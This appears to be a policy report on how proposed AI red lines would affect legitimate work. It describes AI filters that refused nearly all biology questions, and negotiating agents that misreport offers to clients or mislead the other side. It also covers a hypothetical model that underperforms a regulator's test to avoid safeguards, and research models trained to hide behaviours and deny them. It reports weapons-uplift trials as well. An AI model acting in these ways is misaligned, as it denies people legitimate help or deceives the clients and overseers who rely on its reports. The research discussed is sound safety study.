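| Negotiating | The other side | The client's limit | Yes, if the client and auditor can see the true figure |
| Running a decoy server | An intruder | Whether the server and its files are real | Yes, the security team set it up |
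| Authorised phishing test | The client's staff | Who sent the message | Yes, the client's managers ordered it |
| Role-play | Usually nobody | Nothing, if the user asked for the character | Yes, if the developer can see the instructions |
| Keeping a client's secrets | Usually nobody | Nothing, if the assistant openly declines to answer | Yes, if the assistant doesn't hide its refusals |

Some of these products work only if the overseer knows the truth. An AI system that runs a decoy server might invent plausible files and respond to an intruder's commands, but the security team needs an accurate record to learn from the intrusion. A company that orders a phishing test, in which a model writes fake emails to see which employees click, also wants accurate results. The company's consent matters, as it does in authorised intrusion testing.

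Role-play is harmless in most products but can complicate enforcement. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) counts a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model's default assistant character believes, even when it fits the role the model is playing. By that definition, a chatbot playing a flat-earther at a user's request lies when it says the Earth is flat. Many lie detectors do not reliably flag such falsehoods, so an inspector who trusted one could miss a false safety report that a model gave in character.

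Developers also have trouble making assistants discreet enough. In *Loyal Agents* (2026), GPT-5.5 revealed a user's budget during a rental negotiation. Refusing to answer would have kept the budget secret without lying to the landlord. A law firm's assistant can likewise decline to give a regulator privileged documents, and the regulator, knowing that something is missing, can go to court. But a regulator has no reason to look further if an assistant falsely denies having helped with a cyberattack.

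IDAIS forbids the capability as well as the act, so an agent that bluffs expertly might still be in breach if it could also fool its designers. But the designers can read the agent's logs, repeat a test and examine the model's internal signals, which an opponent can't do. A developer could therefore comply by improving these checks, without reducing the agent's ability to bluff.

### A purchasing agent that hides its client's limit

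Suppose a clinic asks an AI agent to buy an ultrasound scanner for no more than $20,000. The seller would accept $15,000, though the agent doesn't know this, so the two sides are bargaining over the $5,000 difference. When the seller asks about the clinic's budget, the agent says it would prefer to discuss the scanner, mentions a competitor's genuine quote and offers $15,500. They settle on $16,500.

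The agent's log records the $20,000 limit, every offer and the question the agent declined to answer. Separate software copies each message into the log as the agent sends it, so the record doesn't depend on the agent's own account. The seller has no access to the log, but the clinic's manager can read it immediately, and an auditor can later compare it with the seller's emails.

A client has good reason to want this secrecy. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tested negotiating agents on simulated refunds, bills and sales. A simple rule-based agent that never revealed its client's limit captured an average of 70% of the available gain, which for the clinic would be $3,500. When Liu added one sentence disclosing the limit, the agent captured nothing, because the simulated opponent offered exactly the limit. Real opponents often fail to exploit such a disclosure, so the clinic would probably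 lose less than $3,500.

The agent can keep the limit secret without lying, but many models lie anyway. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), Miceli-Barone and two colleagues had five models bargain over groceries. GPT-5.2, one of the five, rated the models' honesty from 0 to 4, where 2 means withholding information without lying. When only one side knew both sides' limits, that side's average score was between 1.0 and 1.3, and its misleading claims didn't get it better deals. As the seller, Claude Sonnet 4.6 captured 48% of the available gain when both sides knew the limits, but only 29% when it alone knew them.

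Human agents have long had to keep secrets from the other side while being honest with their clients. Liu takes five duties from the American law of agency, including confidentiality and candour, and finds that current models often fail at confidentiality. Across 17 models, agents revealed the client's limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations. In 0% to 27% of negotiations, they asked the client to approve an amount that the other side had not offered, though only one model exceeded 7%. Some of those requests may have been proposals for a counter-offer rather than false reports. Gemma-4-26B-A4B revealed the limit in only 2% of negotiations and made such requests in no more than 7%, so a model can keep a client's limit from a seller and still be mostly candid with the client.

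The clinic's agent would not cross the IDAIS line by lying about prices. If it falsely told the seller that the clinic couldn't afford more than $16,000, it would be deceiving someone the rule doesn't protect. If it falsely told the clinic that the seller had refused to go below $18,000, it would be deceiving its own client. That would be a serious defect in a product, but the clinic is neither a designer nor a regulator, and the price of a scanner has nothing to do with the other red lines. The rule would apply if the agent could spend part of the budget on servers for unapproved copies of itself and reliably hide this from its developer, but no clinic needs an agent with that ability.

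### Systems that pass for human

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* includes, as one example, a ban on AI systems that "deceive users into believing they are interacting with a human" without disclosing that they are AI. This affects ordinary business more directly than the IDAIS rule does. A customer-service chatbot that calls itself Emma and pretends to type slowly would cross the line. If its opening message said it was an AI system, it would comply and could still correct a customer's bill. The company might lose some sales if customers prefer dealing with people, but those sales would depend on customers mistaking the chatbot for a person.

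Some research is harder to accommodate. A psychologist testing whether people can tell a chatbot from a person can't label the chatbot in each conversation. She can warn participants that some of their partners will be AI systems, get their consent and tell them afterwards which partners were AI. The Global Call doesn't specify whether such a general warning counts as disclosure. Cicero might also have crossed this line. According to *AI Deception*, it lied to a player about having a girlfriend, which may have made it seem human.

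Drafters could exempt studies whose participants consent to temporary deception and learn the truth soon afterwards. Experiments on unsuspecting members of an online forum would remain forbidden because those people never agreed to take part. Researchers would then learn somewhat less about how AI persuades people in everyday life.

Fraud prevention raises a similar problem. A phone company might use a bot that poses as a confused pensioner to keep fraudsters talking, and the bot is useless if it admits to being an AI system. The word "users" may already exempt the bot, because the fraudster is its target and not its user. The same reading would exempt a phishing test in which a model poses as a colleague. Drafters should make these exemptions explicit, since a court could easily decide that anyone who talks to a bot is using it.

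### Models that researchers train to mislead

Researchers sometimes train models to mislead so that they can test lie detectors on known examples of deception. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving describe 13 such models that they built at the UK AI Security Institute. One secretly assumes that the user is a woman, another invents academic citations, and another deliberately does badly at maths when the question is in English. Each is meant to deny its behaviour when asked. *AuditBench* (2026) provides models with 14 hidden behaviours, including political loyalties, to test whether auditors can discover them.

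Most of these models don't cross the IDAIS line, because their lies have nothing to do with the other red lines. A model trained to hide an ability to carry out cyberattacks would come much closer, and that is the kind of lie a regulator would most want to detect. It wouldn't deceive its makers, who would know about the ability. But if it could reliably fool a second team that hadn't been told, it could probably fool a regulator too. The laboratory might then violate a ban on the capability itself, even though it had deceived nobody without their consent.

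Researchers could avoid this by instructing an ordinary model to lie, but the results would make some lie detectors look much more reliable than they are. Cooney and colleagues tested three detectors that examine a model's internal signals or the probabilities it gives to possible answers. Their median accuracy was 81% to 85% when the researchers had told the models to lie, but fell to between 50% and 65% on models trained to lie, where guessing would score 50%. A fourth detector, which reads the model's written reasoning, scored 82%, partly because the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning revealed their lies.

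Models trained to lie are imperfect stand-ins for a dangerous model. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that training may teach a model to give false answers by reflex, with no hidden belief for a detector to find. Banning research on such models would still make the red line on deception harder to enforce. IDAIS wants developers to demonstrate that their systems won't cross the red lines, and they can't do that convincingly with detectors that nobody has tested on models that lie well.

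An exemption is therefore worth having, and the EU's AI Act already contains one. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) explain in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* that the Act bans certain harmful deceptive techniques but exempts research done before a product reaches the market. They think this leaves researchers with too little guidance, and propose four levels of precaution modelled on those for biological laboratories. The level would depend on the harm the work could enable, whatever the researchers intended. At the highest level, which covers systems designed to evade detection, laboratories would have to notify a regulator, commission outside security audits and restrict publication.

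For the IDAIS line, notification is the most useful of these conditions, because a regulator who knows what a model is hiding is much less likely to misunderstand it. Restricting publication would hinder research more, because outside researchers depend on public models like those that Cooney and colleagues released. But a leaked model with a dangerous secret might be hard to repair. Starace and colleagues cite an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which standard safety training failed to remove deliberately implanted deception, and one form of the training taught models to hide the deception better.

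### Whether permitted deception spreads to overseers

A company that trains an agent to bluff opponents might find that the agent also becomes less honest with its developers. As of December 2026, no known experiment tests this directly. The closest is by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, who trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to bargain by rewarding it for profit. Training it as a seller raised the sale price by up to 47% of the available gain and lowered its honesty score by up to 0.72 points. Training it as a buyer lowered the price by about 45% of the available gain and its honesty score by 0.35 points. The researchers did not reward the model for lying, but they measured its honesty only towards the other bargainer, not towards its developers.

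Deception also seems to carry over from one competition to another. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents that adapted their strategies through repeated competition became more deceptive, and deceptive strategies transferred to new scenarios better than honest strategies did. But an agent's conduct can vary greatly with the situation. *When Agents Lie* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 broke its commitments in 96.7% of trials in one game and 15.3% in another, so it is risky to predict how a model will treat an inspector from how it treats an opponent.

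Other experiments show that bad behaviour trained on one subject can spread to others, though none of them used permitted deception. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025), training data with only 1% misaligned examples made a model behave dishonestly. Developers can try to limit this spread by presenting the bad behaviour as part of a role during training. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), this cut misaligned answers from 11% to 6%. A different description cut them to 2%, but the rate rose to 13% with certain test prompts. In models trained to give risky advice, a related method in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reduced misaligned answers on other subjects from 41% to 17%.

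Training a model to be honest with everyone isn't a complete solution, because the Among Us experiment shows that general honesty makes a bluffing product worse. A developer needs a model that misleads opponents but tells inspectors the truth. To test whether a bluffing model is still honest with inspectors, researchers could train one copy of a model to bluff, leave another copy without that training, and ask both about abilities the researchers had already measured. Until someone runs this test, a games company can limit the risk by using its bluffing model only for games.

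### Who gains from a deceived overseer

Misleading an overseer doesn't make any product in the table better at its job, and the incentive to do so comes from regulation. Suppose a company has a model that can plan serious cyberattacks, and the law requires six months of work on safeguards before release. If the model underperforms in the regulator's test, the company can sell it immediately and earn six months of extra revenue. Honest customers also benefit because they get a useful model sooner.

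That gain is real, but it comes entirely from avoiding the safeguards. The model could do the same work for the same customers after an honest test. If the company thinks the safeguards are excessive, it can publish its evidence and ask the regulator to change the rule. It may lose that argument even when it is right, which would delay a useful product for no good reason. But if companies were allowed to mislead the regulator whenever they disagreed with a rule, they would in effect be exempt from regulation, including those whose models really are dangerous. The company can keep genuine trade secrets by openly declining to disclose them.

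The company would also put itself at risk. A model that can hide dangerous abilities from expert inspectors could hide things from the company's staff too, and the company could not reliably detect this with current lie detectors.

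## Teaching, medicine and the baseline for weapons uplift

A toxicology lecturer who explains how nerve agents affect the body is training better doctors, but she also teaches her students things a poisoner could use. An AI tutor that gave the same lecture to a million people might break a red line against systems that "facilitate" the development of weapons.

The two kinds of help differ in uplift, meaning how much more a person could do with the AI system than without it. The lecture's content is in any toxicology textbook, so hearing it from an AI tutor brings someone who wants a weapon no closer to having one. He would be closer if the system worked out why his own attempt had failed, which a textbook can't do.

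The experts who test Anthropic's models score uplift against a baseline of ordinary teaching material. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a score of 0 means nothing useful beyond "textbooks/simple web search". A 1 is comparable to a junior specialist's work, a 2 saves an expert meaningful time, a 3 is like consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 is a rare insight that few experts could provide. Most lessons would score 0 or 1, even on alarming subjects.

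Good tutors also give specific help. A student whose cell cultures keep dying wants someone to work out what she is doing wrong, and a weapon-maker might need the same answer. A single answer therefore rarely shows whether the system is teaching or helping with a weapon.

### Uplift as a difference and as a ratio

Suppose that a proportion *p* of people complete a task without an AI system and a proportion *q* complete it with one. Uplift can be the difference, *q* − *p*, or the ratio, *q* ÷ *p*. If the success rate rises from 0.1% to 0.3%, the difference is 0.2 percentage points and the ratio is 3. A government that wants to know how many more attacks to expect needs the difference, multiplied by the number of people who would try. If 1,000 people try, it should expect two more successes. The ratio is better for comparing tasks of different difficulty, but it can make a negligible risk look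 serious, because a rise from one in a million to three in a million also gives a ratio of 3.

Both measures depend on what the comparison group has. In the invented figures below, 12% of novices complete a test project with a new AI model.

| What the comparison group has | Success without the new model | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.5% | 11.5 points | 24 |
| A textbook | 3% | 9 points | 4 |
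| Internet search | 8% | 4 points | 1.5 |
| An existing open-weight model | 10% | 2 points | 1.2 |

A red line against models that double a novice's chance of success would forbid this model if the baseline were a textbook but allow it if the baseline were internet search. Drafters who write "substantially increase", as IDAIS did, have to choose a baseline as well as a numerical threshold.

Anthropic compares its models with the internet, which it calls "the most easily accessible alternative". This is a sensible baseline for estimating what a model adds today. Comparing them with having no help at all would be a poor choice, because information already available in public libraries would count as uplift.

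### Whether the baseline should move

Free AI models improve every year, so a baseline set by what the public can already use will rise. Suppose each new model makes a novice a fifth more likely to succeed than the best free model does, and a free model catches up a year later. No release comes close to doubling the novice's chance, so none breaks the red line. After ten years, though, a novice is about six times as likely to succeed as at the start (1.2^10 ≈ 6.2). A moving baseline also rewards a company for publishing a dangerous model's weights, because its next model then looks less dangerous by comparison.

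The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework instead uses a fixed baseline, comparing a model's help with the tools available in 2021. This would prevent the gradual rise, since in the same example the fourth new model would cross the line by more than doubling a novice's original chance. But every later model would cross it too, including free ones that anybody can already download. Banning a school's AI tutor at that point would deprive students of a useful product while denying a determined attacker almost nothing.

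Drafters could use a fixed baseline to decide whether a model needs controls, and a current one to decide which answers those controls should block. A powerful model would then need safeguards even if its rivals were just as powerful, but it could still explain anything in a standard textbook. This approach works for a prohibition on release but not for an outright ban, which has no controls to adjust.

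### What the trials found

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with this kind of laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory between June and August 2025. Participants worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Staff gave no technical help and judged the results without knowing who had used AI.

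Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, but with so few successes the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%), but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The interval around that estimate runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so it includes the possibility that AI reduced success.

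The AI group also got further before failing, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often suggested the wrong materials for a task that required analysing genetic sequences. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a careful hand movement or a healthy cell.

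These results are only modestly reassuring about mid-2025 models. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the much lower rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and let participants do the tasks separately. They warn against treating the result as a worst case, since newer models and more practised users may do better. As of December, no similar trial with 2026 models is known.

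The trial also shows that this kind of uplift closely resembles education. The tasks were ordinary laboratory skills, and many of the participants were biology students. If a future model helped more of them finish, security analysts would count that as uplift, even though a university would consider it good teaching.

AI made a much bigger difference to work done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Participants worked on eight sets of biology problems relevant to weapons, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Experts with only the internet had been tested on four of the sets, and the novices with AI did better than them on three. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use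 information despite the models' safeguards.

Both trials used mostly the same generation of models, so newer AI can't explain the gap between 4.16 and 1.4. Answering a question well is easier than keeping cells alive for weeks. Zhang and colleagues' groups were also small. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds answered most of the written questions, and 47 with scientific training did the programming tasks. Some participants had evaluated language models before, which most attackers would not have done. In both trials the researchers had to block the AI answers that search engines now show, so "internet only" describes the internet as it was a few years ago.

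*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) draws the same distinction between "real uplift" and uplift in knowledge. Its pilot study of people with no laboratory experience was too small to give a statistically significant result, but the researchers identified several points in the exchange between person and AI where controls might limit misuse without restricting beneficial uses.

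### The developers' own studies

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven leading developers and listed a trial with human participants for only one, Anthropic. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

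*Claude 4*, an online primer, gives the results for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. The internet group scored 25% on average and the group with Claude scored 63%, each plus or minus 13 points. The ratio was 2.53, slightly below Anthropic's limit of 2.8 for acceptable risk. The ratio is very uncertain because the groups were small, and pairing opposite ends of the two ranges gives values from 1.3 to 6.3. A good score also means that the document was convincing, whereas Hong and colleagues measured whether people could do the work.

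The trial exposed a flaw in measuring uplift as a ratio. If the comparison group scores 25%, even a perfect score gives a ratio of only 4. *Claude 4 You Safety and Alignment*, a post on LessWrong, notes that a fivefold increase would require a score of 125%. The post quotes a reply conceding that the metric is "a bit weird in the way it caps out". A ratio threshold is therefore harder to cross when the comparison group does well, even if the model would let nearly everyone succeed.

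Anthropic's 2026 studies used stronger models but were still small. *Section 2*, an online summary of Claude Mythos Preview's system card, reports that people using the model in a virology planning trial made an average of 4.3 critical mistakes, compared with 6.6 for users of the older Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete protocol. In a Claude Mythos 5 study, seven chemists with doctorates had access to the model and three had only the internet. Those with the model did significantly better, but a comparison group of three could easily be unrepresentative. Five teams that included people from outside biology also planned biological attacks with Mythos 5's help. They reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but all of their plans had critical gaps.

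Anthropic's most worrying result came from a peaceful task, designing a defence for crops against an imaginary engineered disease. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to do it with Mythos 5. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist beat all three teams that had one. Graders estimated that the work would otherwise have taken 40 to 95 working days. With the later Mythos 5.1, the teams with specialists did slightly better, but graders still couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart.

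Every team had the model, so the exercise couldn't measure uplift by comparing people with AI to people without it. It did suggest that a generalist with AI can do some of a leading specialist's work. That would be very useful to a plant-breeding company, and Anthropic fears a weapons programme would want it too.

Expert ratings can also vary widely. When three chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1 on the scale from 0 to 4, two judged it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it 0.

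### How companies turn the evidence into thresholds

Anthropic sorts models by whom they could help and with what kind of weapon. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a known chemical or biological weapon and use it with potentially catastrophic results. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. OpenAI's High level for biology and chemistry resembles CB-1, and a model reaches it if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools of 2021 did.

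None of these definitions contains a number, so the companies have to decide how much help is "significant" or "meaningful". Anthropic tends to be cautious. Claude Opus 4 scored below the 2.8 limit, but the company applied its stricter protections anyway, calling this "a precautionary and provisional action" (quoted in Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*). Anthropic still finds it hard to say whether any model passes CB-1 and treats its leading models as if they did, including Claude Opus 5 in July 2026.

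Companies can be this cautious because when a model crosses CB-1 or High, they must add safeguards before release but don't have to withdraw it. If a red line forbade any system with CB-1 capabilities, and regulators applied Anthropic's standard of doubt, they would have to ban the Claude models that students and programmers use every day. The reply that red lines are narrow would then be wrong about the weapons line. That reply is much more plausible for a release prohibition, because a company could keep selling the model as long as it blocked the dangerous help.

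A ban set at CB-2 would be narrower, since Anthropic has not yet judged any model to have crossed that threshold. But the company called its decision on Mythos 5 "much less clear and obvious" than earlier ones, and thought the model might already replace world-class experts in a few areas. It therefore restricted access to advanced biology, even though it had officially placed the model below the threshold. Anthropic says Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, doesn't reach CB-2 either.

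A company can also change the threshold. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, CB-2 used to concern help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", but Anthropic reworded it to require that a model could replace world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new wording sounds harder to meet, because a model can help a team of experts considerably without replacing any of them. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique, urges Anthropic to run more trials with people and to commission independent risk assessments.

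### What the filters cost students, clinicians and toxicologists

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. The company's own apps sent blocked questions to an older, less capable Claude model. In other companies' software built on Fable 5, blocked questions got no answer unless the developer had arranged a substitute. Anthropic chose to block so broadly because refining the filters before launch would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people with no interest in biology.

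The testing firm Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. Another firm, Artificial Analysis, found that the older model took over on about 8% of tasks in a general test, mostly science questions. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the commentator thezvi called the range of blocked biology questions "sometimes comically" broad. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* reports that Anthropic admitted its safeguards had been too stringent.

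In August the company retrained the biology filter with more detailed rules about harmless uses. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology-related switches to the older model by about 85%. Students should now get answers to ordinary biology questions, and clinicians should get more help with symptoms and laboratory results.

Toxicologists gained much less, because the filter still blocks toxicology, virology and the design of molecules. Anthropic concedes that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable" for professional biology research and drug development. It gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by studying the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A chemist working on a similar drug today would ask questions very similar to those of someone trying to poison people. She can still ask the less capable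 model, or apply for vetted access to a version with fewer restrictions.

The 85% cut doesn't show how often the filter is wrong, because it counts correct and mistaken blocks together. The refusal rates in the September system card don't show this either. Fable 5.1 refused 0.34% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects in Anthropic's own app, and none when testers used it without the app's instructions. But Anthropic ran those tests without the extra filters it uses in practice, so the figures cover only refusals by the model itself. The filters could still block most of a toxicologist's work requests, even if the model refused none of them.

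Anthropic says that, as of September, biology is among the categories where its filters make the fewest mistaken blocks. For that reason, it charges users for biology requests that the filter blocks before the model answers, to discourage people from repeatedly probing the filter. Researchers therefore also pay for requests that the filter blocks by mistake.

### Why a good filter blocks mostly innocent people

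When harmful requests are rare, even an accurate filter blocks more innocent requests than harmful ones. In an invented example, an AI company receives a million biology and chemistry questions a day, 20 of them from people trying to make a weapon. Its filter blocks 95% of the harmful questions and 1% of the innocent ones.

| | Harmful questions | Innocent questions |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 20 | 999,980 |
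| Blocked | 19 | about 10,000 |
| Answered | 1 | about 989,980 |

The filter blocks more than 500 innocent questions for every harmful one, so almost everyone it blocks is innocent. If the company cut the error rate to 0.1%, the filter would still block about 1,000 innocent questions a day, or 53 for each harmful one.

The mistakes would also fall unevenly. If 20,000 of the innocent questions come from toxicologists and virologists, whose work resembles weapons research, and the filter blocks 40% of them, it makes 8,000 mistakes. If it blocks only 0.2% of everyone else's questions, it makes about 2,000 more, and the overall error rate is still 1%. A regulator who looked only at that average would miss that toxicologists find the product close to useless while students hardly notice the filter.

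The filter may still be a good idea. If each mistaken block wastes two minutes, users lose about 330 hours a day to the 10,000 blocks, which might be acceptable for a small reduction in the chance of a pandemic. The harm is much greater if the older model can't answer and a drug project stalls. The filter also gives less protection than you'd expect from the 95% figure, because an attacker can rephrase a blocked question and try again.

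The company could block fewer legitimate questions by judging whole conversations, since a person making a weapon needs many answers, while a student revising for an exam usually asks about a whole syllabus. It could also check toxicologists' credentials and apply a looser filter to their accounts. That might prevent most of the 8,000 mistaken blocks, as long as the people who asked the 20 harmful questions couldn't pass the same check.

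## Life-science research that overlaps with weapons work

A toxicologist whose questions trigger an AI company's filter has usually broken no law, even if she studies poisons that armies have used. The biological and chemical weapons treaties allow work with almost any dangerous substance for peaceful or protective purposes. A red line based on what an AI system can do doesn't account for purpose, so it could forbid help that some drug, vaccine and virus research needs.

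### How the weapons treaties judge research

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, counts a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and the type and quantity fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical weapons. Lawyers call this approach the general purpose criterion. Because it doesn't depend on a list of named agents, it also covers agents that nobody has invented yet.

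A laboratory may keep a small sample of a lethal virus to test a vaccine. If the laboratory grew enough to contaminate a city, the quantity alone would be inconsistent with vaccine testing. The Chemical Weapons Convention also limits each country to one tonne of the most tightly controlled chemicals, whatever the purpose.

Inspectors can weigh a stockpile, but an AI system's answer has no comparable quantity. An explanation of how a virus enters human cells can help a vaccine designer or a weapon-maker, and either needs to read it only once. A red line for AI therefore can't simply copy the treaties' test. It would need other evidence of purpose, such as who is asking and what else they have asked.

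Part of the weapons red line in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* would prohibit deploying AI systems that violate the Biological Weapons Convention or the Chemical Weapons Convention. This part has little effect by itself, because the conventions bind states and an AI system produces information, not germs or chemicals. The conventions' bans on helping anyone make these weapons are more relevant, but they too bind states.

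Most of the line's effect comes from its other part, which covers systems that "facilitate" the development of weapons. Its defenders could argue that the word "weapons" already includes the purpose test, because a drug company's toxic chemical isn't a weapon under Article II. That reading would protect the company's chemist but not the firm that sold her the AI tool. The line applies to the system, and a system that helped one person make a chemical weapon has facilitated weapons development, even if it also helped a thousand chemists do legitimate work.

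### A drug-discovery model that proposed poisons

Drug companies use AI models to predict whether a molecule will be toxic before they spend money making it. In 2022, Fabio Urbina and three colleagues showed that they could alter such a model to generate toxic molecules instead. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by scientific advisers to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the altered model generated tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted to be very toxic, including some related to known chemical warfare agents. Russell probably had this case in mind when he warned the senators about drug discovery.

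The experiment took place entirely on a computer, so nobody knows how many of the molecules would be stable, practical to produce or as toxic as the model predicted. It led to a warning but no new medicine. Urbina and his colleagues could have made much the same point by searching for molecules with a less dangerous property, though fewer governments might have paid attention.

The experiment implies that a model that screens out toxic compounds in ordinary drug research can also be used to select them. A developer can remove much of a chatbot's knowledge of weapons and still have a good chatbot, but a drug-discovery model without toxicity prediction would let dangerous candidates through to later testing. Banning toxicity prediction would take away a tool that makes medicines safer.

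A restricted tool could meet some researchers' needs. An online service might report only whether a molecule passes a safety limit, which is most of what a chemist needs to choose between possible drugs. It would be much less useful for finding the deadliest molecule. Researchers who develop antidotes need to know how toxic the worst substances are, so they would need vetted access to the full version.

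Such restrictions work only on tools that a company hosts. The OPCW report notes that people can install some open-source chemistry tools on their own computers, and that some vendors do little or nothing to verify their users. It identifies measures for vendors, including checking users' identities and purposes, blocking attempts to design prohibited chemicals, and testing models for dangerous abilities before release. A chemist with a legitimate project could still use a tool supplied under these conditions.

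### What the chemical weapons organisation wants from AI

The FAQ of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* suggests that the OPCW report could form the basis of emerging red lines, because it has begun to list ways of misusing AI. But the report also recommends that the OPCW explore AI tools that would map the chemicals resembling known warfare agents and predict how toxic and detectable they are, and how someone might make them. According to the report, thousands of potential relatives of known agents may be similarly lethal but fall outside current controls, and the OPCW should identify such threats early.

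This lawful, protective work needs the ability that a weapons red line describes, so the OPCW couldn't use a system without it. A system that finds unknown agents and ways to make them could, in the IDAIS wording, "substantially increase" people's ability to design chemical weapons if the wrong people got hold of it. A ban on deployment might not cover the system if drafters made clear that use inside one secure organisation doesn't count, but a ban on the capability would need an exemption.

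The exemption could be narrow, since few organisations have a good reason to search for new chemical weapons. An exempted tool that maps potential weapons would be a valuable target for spies. It would need at least as much protection as the proposed staff chatbot, which the report recommends cutting off from outside networks.

Other protective uses are easier to accommodate. Many detectors identify a chemical by comparing its signal with a library of known signals, so they can fail to identify one that is not in the library. AI models can predict the signals of chemicals that no laboratory has measured. Little public information exists about the nerve agents covered by the four entries that states added to the convention's most restricted list in 2020. The OPCW report suggests that predicting these agents' physical properties could help the organisation choose protective and detection equipment.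 Someone building a weapon would gain much less from a predicted detector signal than from instructions for making the chemical, so drafters could treat the two differently.

The report also applies the purpose test in its advice on spotting misuse. Its proposed warning signs include work on highly toxic chemicals "without legitimate context" and the use of anonymised connections for sensitive queries. It recommends that national authorities be able to recognise such signs, and adds that people may misuse AI through ignorance as well as malice. A pattern of questions is weaker evidence than a large stockpile of nerve agent, which is hard to explain away. A careful person can spread questions across several services or invent an employer.

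### Genome models without human viruses

Biologists also use AI models that learn from DNA much as language models learn from text. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) presents one of the largest, which was trained on 9 trillion letters of DNA to predict the next letter. The training data excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. Arc Institute, the research institute that led the project, says in *Evo 2* that it left them out for safety reasons. The institute confirmed that the model became worse at making predictions about human viruses, and that the proteins the model generated for disease-causing viruses were "effectively random".

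Evo 2 remained useful for much research that did not depend on human viruses. Arc Institute reports that one team used it to estimate how variants of a gene affect the risk of Alzheimer's disease. Another team tested how well it classified genetic variants in farm animals. The model scored 0.921 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and 0.844 on a harder comparison between variants of the same type. A third team made a compact version for studying how DNA folds inside cells, which cut the time and memory needed for that work by a factor of 500.

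Virologists lost the most when Evo 2's makers excluded every virus that infects plants or animals, including people. The model is a poor choice for a vaccine designer who wants to predict which mutations would let a virus escape the immunity that a vaccine provides. The exclusion also hurt researchers who study viruses of crops and livestock, though there is a security argument for leaving those out too, since a weapon could target a country's food supply.

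Other developers have made different choices.

| Model | Purpose | How its makers treated viruses |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 web server | Predicting the shapes of proteins | It refuses certain viral proteins |
| ESM3-open | Predicting and designing proteins | They removed viral sequences and listed dangerous agents from the training data |
| Evo 2 | Predicting and generating DNA | They left out viruses of eukaryotes |
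| GENERator | Generating the DNA of eukaryotes | They left out all viruses, for scientific reasons |
| Protein Set Transformer | Studying viral genomes through their proteins | They trained it on viruses, 0.2% of which infect humans |
| LucaVirus | Predicting how viruses evolve and function | They built it specifically for viruses |

The last three models suggest that many biologists could manage with specialised tools. *GENERator* (2025) reports strong results from training on eukaryotes alone, without a very large model. Its developers thought that viral genomes, which follow different rules, would interfere. But they also call modelling viruses together with their hosts a promising direction, so even this team may eventually want the data that Evo 2 omitted.

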